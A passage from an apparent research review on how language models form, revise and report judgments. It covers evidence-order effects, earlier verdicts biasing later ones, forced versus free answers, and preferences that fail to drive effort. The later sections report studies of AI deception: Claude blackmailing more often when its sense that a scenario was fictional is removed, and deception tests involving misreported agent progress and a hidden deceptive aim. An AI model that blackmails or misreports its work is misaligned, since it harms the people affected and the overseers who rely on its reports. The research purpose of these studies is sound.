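The order of evidence can also change how much each piece affects a verdict. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same finding first, fourth, seventh or tenth among neutral findings. In four models, it moved the stated belief further when it came first. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports that the first of several conflicting pieces of evidence dominated in seven models with 8 to 120 billion parameters.

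A model would show this pattern if it formed a first impression that later evidence only partly revised. It would also show the pattern if it generally attended more to early text, without having formed any judgment, so these results alone are not evidence that an early judgment resists change.

Research suggests that people show different biases depending on whether they update their beliefs as evidence arrives or only at the end. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, found that many language models depart from this human pattern, and that newer models have stronger positional biases than their predecessors.

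That trend seems to conflict with Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, who report that larger models and written reasoning reduce position bias. They moved the right option through all four places in a multiple-choice question and took the difference between the best and worst accuracy:

$$\Delta = \max_k \text{Acc}_k - \min_k \text{Acc}_k$$

For Qwen3-1.7B, $\Delta$ was 15.3 points when it answered directly and 5.1 when it reasoned first. For DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, it fell from 8.1 to 1.5. The effect of size is uneven, though. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 had a larger $\Delta$ than the 8-billion one when both answered directly (12.1 against 6.6), and GPT-5.2 reached 20.8 on questions in Chinese even with reasoning. The two studies also measure different things, since a multiple-choice question has a right answer regardless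 of order, while a judgment based on mixed evidence leaves more room for order to matter.

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) varied the order of the evidence and the timing of the verdict. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read six simplified criminal cases, each with a part suggesting guilt and a part suggesting innocence, and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. In half of the trials, the model also had to rate guilt after the first part.

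The order of the parts and the extra rating both affected GPT-4o's final rating, though the effect of the extra rating differed in structure from its effect in people. GPT-5.2 showed similar but weaker effects. Prompts that stressed legal expertise, careful thought or justification did not reliably remove them. Since the extra rating adds no facts about the case, an earlier stated verdict can affect a later one. The experiment doesn't show whether the model had formed a verdict after the first part when nobody asked for one.

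### Earlier verdicts in a conversation

Developers often have a model judge many items in one conversation. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether earlier verdicts affect the next one. Eleven models judged whether code was ready for production, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each item came either alone or after 5 to 50 exchanges about other items. The verdicts in those exchanges were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or balanced between the two.

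If $r$ is the verdict that dominated the history, or "no" for a balanced one, the bias score is

$$\text{BS} = P(r \mid \text{history}) - P(r \mid \text{no history})$$

The average was −0.107 after mostly "no", +0.049 after mostly "yes" and −0.097 after a balanced history. Temkit interprets the first figure as a shift towards "no", and concludes that models tend to follow earlier verdicts. But by this formula, a negative score means "no" became less common. GPT-4.1 Nano's token probabilities are consistent with this, since its probability of "yes" rose after both skewed histories. On that reading, all three histories made "yes" more likely.

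The study is therefore good evidence that earlier verdicts change later ones, but not that models copy them. Some of its findings don't depend on the direction of the effect. Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty, and in a smaller test with two models, the position of five skewed exchanges in a conversation of fifty made no difference. The standardised effect was about twice as large on items where a model had been highly inconsistent without any history (0.34 against 0.15), so borderline cases are the most affected.

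Other text in the context can also affect later answers. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for assistants with long memories, whose contexts can accumulate text without the user explicitly adding any.

### Forced answers and free continuations

The form of a request can matter as much as its place. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, stopped models partway through their reasoning and tried to get the answer in two ways. One was a forced answer, the usual measure of commitment during reasoning. For the other, they let the model continue freely eight times from the same point and counted how often it reached the right answer:

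$$\text{recoverability} = \frac{\text{number of correct continuations}}{8}$$

They treated an answer as recoverable from the first point where this reached 0.75, or 0.875 for models with their reasoning mode off. Across five model configurations and three benchmarks, 52% to 88% of the reasoning tokens came after that point. The highest percentages were on programming tasks.

One problem is to compute $1 - 2 + 3 - 4 + \dots + 99 - 100$. The numbers form 50 pairs, each summing to −1, so the answer is −50. The researchers stopped Qwen3-32B after the first 10% of its reasoning and added a phrase telling it to give the final answer. It answered 50. When they instead let it continue freely from the same point, it reached −50 in all eight runs, a recoverability of 8/8. Forcing an answer after 80% of the reasoning still produced 50.

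Another problem defines $f(x) = 2^x$ and asks for $\sqrt{f(f(f(f(1))))}$. Applying $f$ four times gives 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, whose square root is 256. The forced answer was 4, a value from partway through the calculation, while all eight continuations gave 256. After 10% of the reasoning, the answer was recoverable for 70% of 500 competition problems, but forcing produced it for only 34%.

The experiment doesn't establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that models "know the answer before they can say it", because a model can still work out the answer in a free continuation. Qwen3-32B solved 82% of the problems when it reasoned from the beginning, so we would expect a high success rate after the first tenth of the reasoning even if that tenth contained no answer. The paper doesn't report recoverability with none of the reasoning in place, which would have been the natural baseline.

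Wang and Zhu replaced 30% of the tokens in the first tenth of the text with random ones, which lowered recoverability by only 2.8 points. They see this as a sign that the answer is deeply embedded. A simpler explanation is that the model hardly needed that text and could solve the problem again. Elsewhere, they describe recoverability as a measure of behaviour and not a claim about internal states, which is the safer interpretation.

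Forced answers have the opposite weakness, because the phrase that demands an answer changes what the model does next. Writing $a^*$ for the right answer, the researchers relate the gap to the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in probability that the two ways of continuing give to any set of outcomes:

$$P_{\text{free}}(a^*) - P_{\text{forced}}(a^*) \le d_{\text{TV}}(P_{\text{free}}, P_{\text{forced}})$$

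The right answer is one possible outcome, so the inequality must hold. It gives a minimum for how much the phrase changed the model's output, but doesn't explain the change. The gap also depended on the wording of the phrase, ranging from 39 to 94 points across five versions. So a wrong forced answer is only weak evidence that a model was far from the right one. Nor is a correct continuation strong evidence that the model already had the answer.

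### Preferences that do not work as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models that choose consistently between pairs of outcomes want the ones they pick. They asked each of seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies, and used the choices to estimate a utility for each outcome. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944.

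The researchers then had the models write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of three other models compared the two pieces of work without seeing the outcomes. The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt, to check that the quality of the work could change at all:

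| First prompt | Second prompt | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort | No such appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect on quality must be small. The models could do better work when told to, and harmful outcomes made their work worse, so they weren't ignoring the consequences in the prompt. High-ranked outcomes also didn't produce better work than offering no outcome. That comparison matters because even a low-ranked outcome often meant saving lives, which would be a reason to write well whether the outcome ranked high or low.

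*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide in five models. The models' preferences among 72 entities closely predicted which ones they would advise a user to donate to, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often when asked for donation advice about entities they liked less. In a reading test where correct answers would earn money for an entity, two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did worse, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer agentic tasks, preferences had no detectable effect.

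Giving advice about donations means choosing between entities, so it resembles the question that measured the preference. Writing a better essay to bring about a preferred outcome requires more than choosing. The preference vector that controls Gemma's choice between two tasks is evidence that the model uses an evaluation when it chooses. It would take a separate experiment to show that the same evaluation affects how hard the model works, or what it does when it has no options to choose from.

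In an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 registered a conflict between its own preference and a choice written into its reply, but usually defended the choice anyway. The researchers first found which of two states of the world Claude preferred, such as better animal welfare or lower food costs, then wrote the start of its reply so that it picked the other one. Right after "Option A" or "Option B", the Jacobian lens showed "BUT" much more strongly than it did when the opening picked the preferred option. Claude still argued for the option it had ranked lower in 88% of cases. When the opening contained a factual error or gave a third person an implausible preference, Claude argued for the wrong option only 3% of the time.

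Even so, some unstated judgments do affect what a model does. When the same researchers removed Claude's representations of a scenario as fictional, Claude blackmailed more often. To learn whether a particular judgment affects a behaviour, researchers have to test it on that behaviour.

### Training an answer that nobody asks for

If a model's unspoken evaluations are related to what it would say about a situation, then training what it would say might change how it acts. The same researchers tested this with *counterfactual reflection training* on Claude Haiku 4.5:

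1. They took ten thousand tasks from the environments Anthropic uses for training, let Haiku start on each one, and cut the transcript off at a random turn.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They had Haiku write a reply based on principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. They then deleted those principles from the prompt.
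4. They trained Haiku to produce the reply, with no loss on any other part of the transcript.

Training included no examples of a better way for Haiku to continue the task. But the loss on the reply can still change what Haiku computes at earlier tokens, through the same cross-position gradients that make pre-caching possible.

The researchers then tested Haiku without ever asking it to reflect. In one test, it had to summarise the progress of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had created one in the code instead. In the other, it played a professional whose instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim. A model graded the replies from 0 (honest) to 1 (deceptive). The researchers also repeated the tests after removing lens directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active during training:

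| Test | Before training | After training | Before, directions removed | After, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden aim | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

For the invented bug, removing the directions undid most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the training worked by changing what the model represents while it reads, before it writes anything. For the hidden aim, removing them also made the untrained model more deceptive. The difference between the two models fell only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the benefit there must have come from something else. Practice at writing about honesty could also make a model more honest in general. Training on the same reflections attached to the wrong transcripts would show how much the match between situation and reflection matters.

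In this training, the developer directly rewarded thoughtful replies to "What should you be considering?", so such a reply is weaker evidence about the model's behaviour than it was before. Haiku's behaviour did improve, but only the tests that left out the question could show that.

### What evaluators can do

Varying the order takes little effort. With two options, an evaluator can ask in both orders. With a long document, they can try putting the question before it, after it, and in both places. The differences between orders are worth reporting along with the average. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) distinguishes position biases that only break ties from those that distort a real preference. If a model strongly prefers kettle A in one order and kettle B in the other, an average near 50% would wrongly suggest that it is indifferent.

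A fresh context for each item is a better precaution than a balanced conversation. In Temkit's main experiment, a balanced history shifted verdicts almost as much as a history of mostly "no". Temkit also found that "no" became steadily more common when items came in a fixed order but not when they were interleaved, though the fixed order ran from clearly good items to clearly bad ones, so an unbiased judge would have produced the same trend. When the task involves a long document, the evaluator can still use a fresh context by supplying the document again with each question and leaving out the earlier verdicts.

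Readouts fail in different ways, so it helps to compare them. An evaluator can force an answer, let the model continue freely, and probe its vectors if they are available. If a forced answer changes with the wording of the demand, the evaluator needs a second method before concluding that the model doesn't know. If free continuations succeed, running them again without the partial reasoning will show whether that text helped. Vectors can help when a reply depends on its format. The label-free readout still predicted a model's original judgment after a negated question had led the model to contradict itself. An evaluator can also compare Gemma's confidence, cached at the line break after its answer, with the rating it states later. For preferences, the most relevant readout is behaviour, such as the quality of an essay the model writes when its preferred outcome is at stake.
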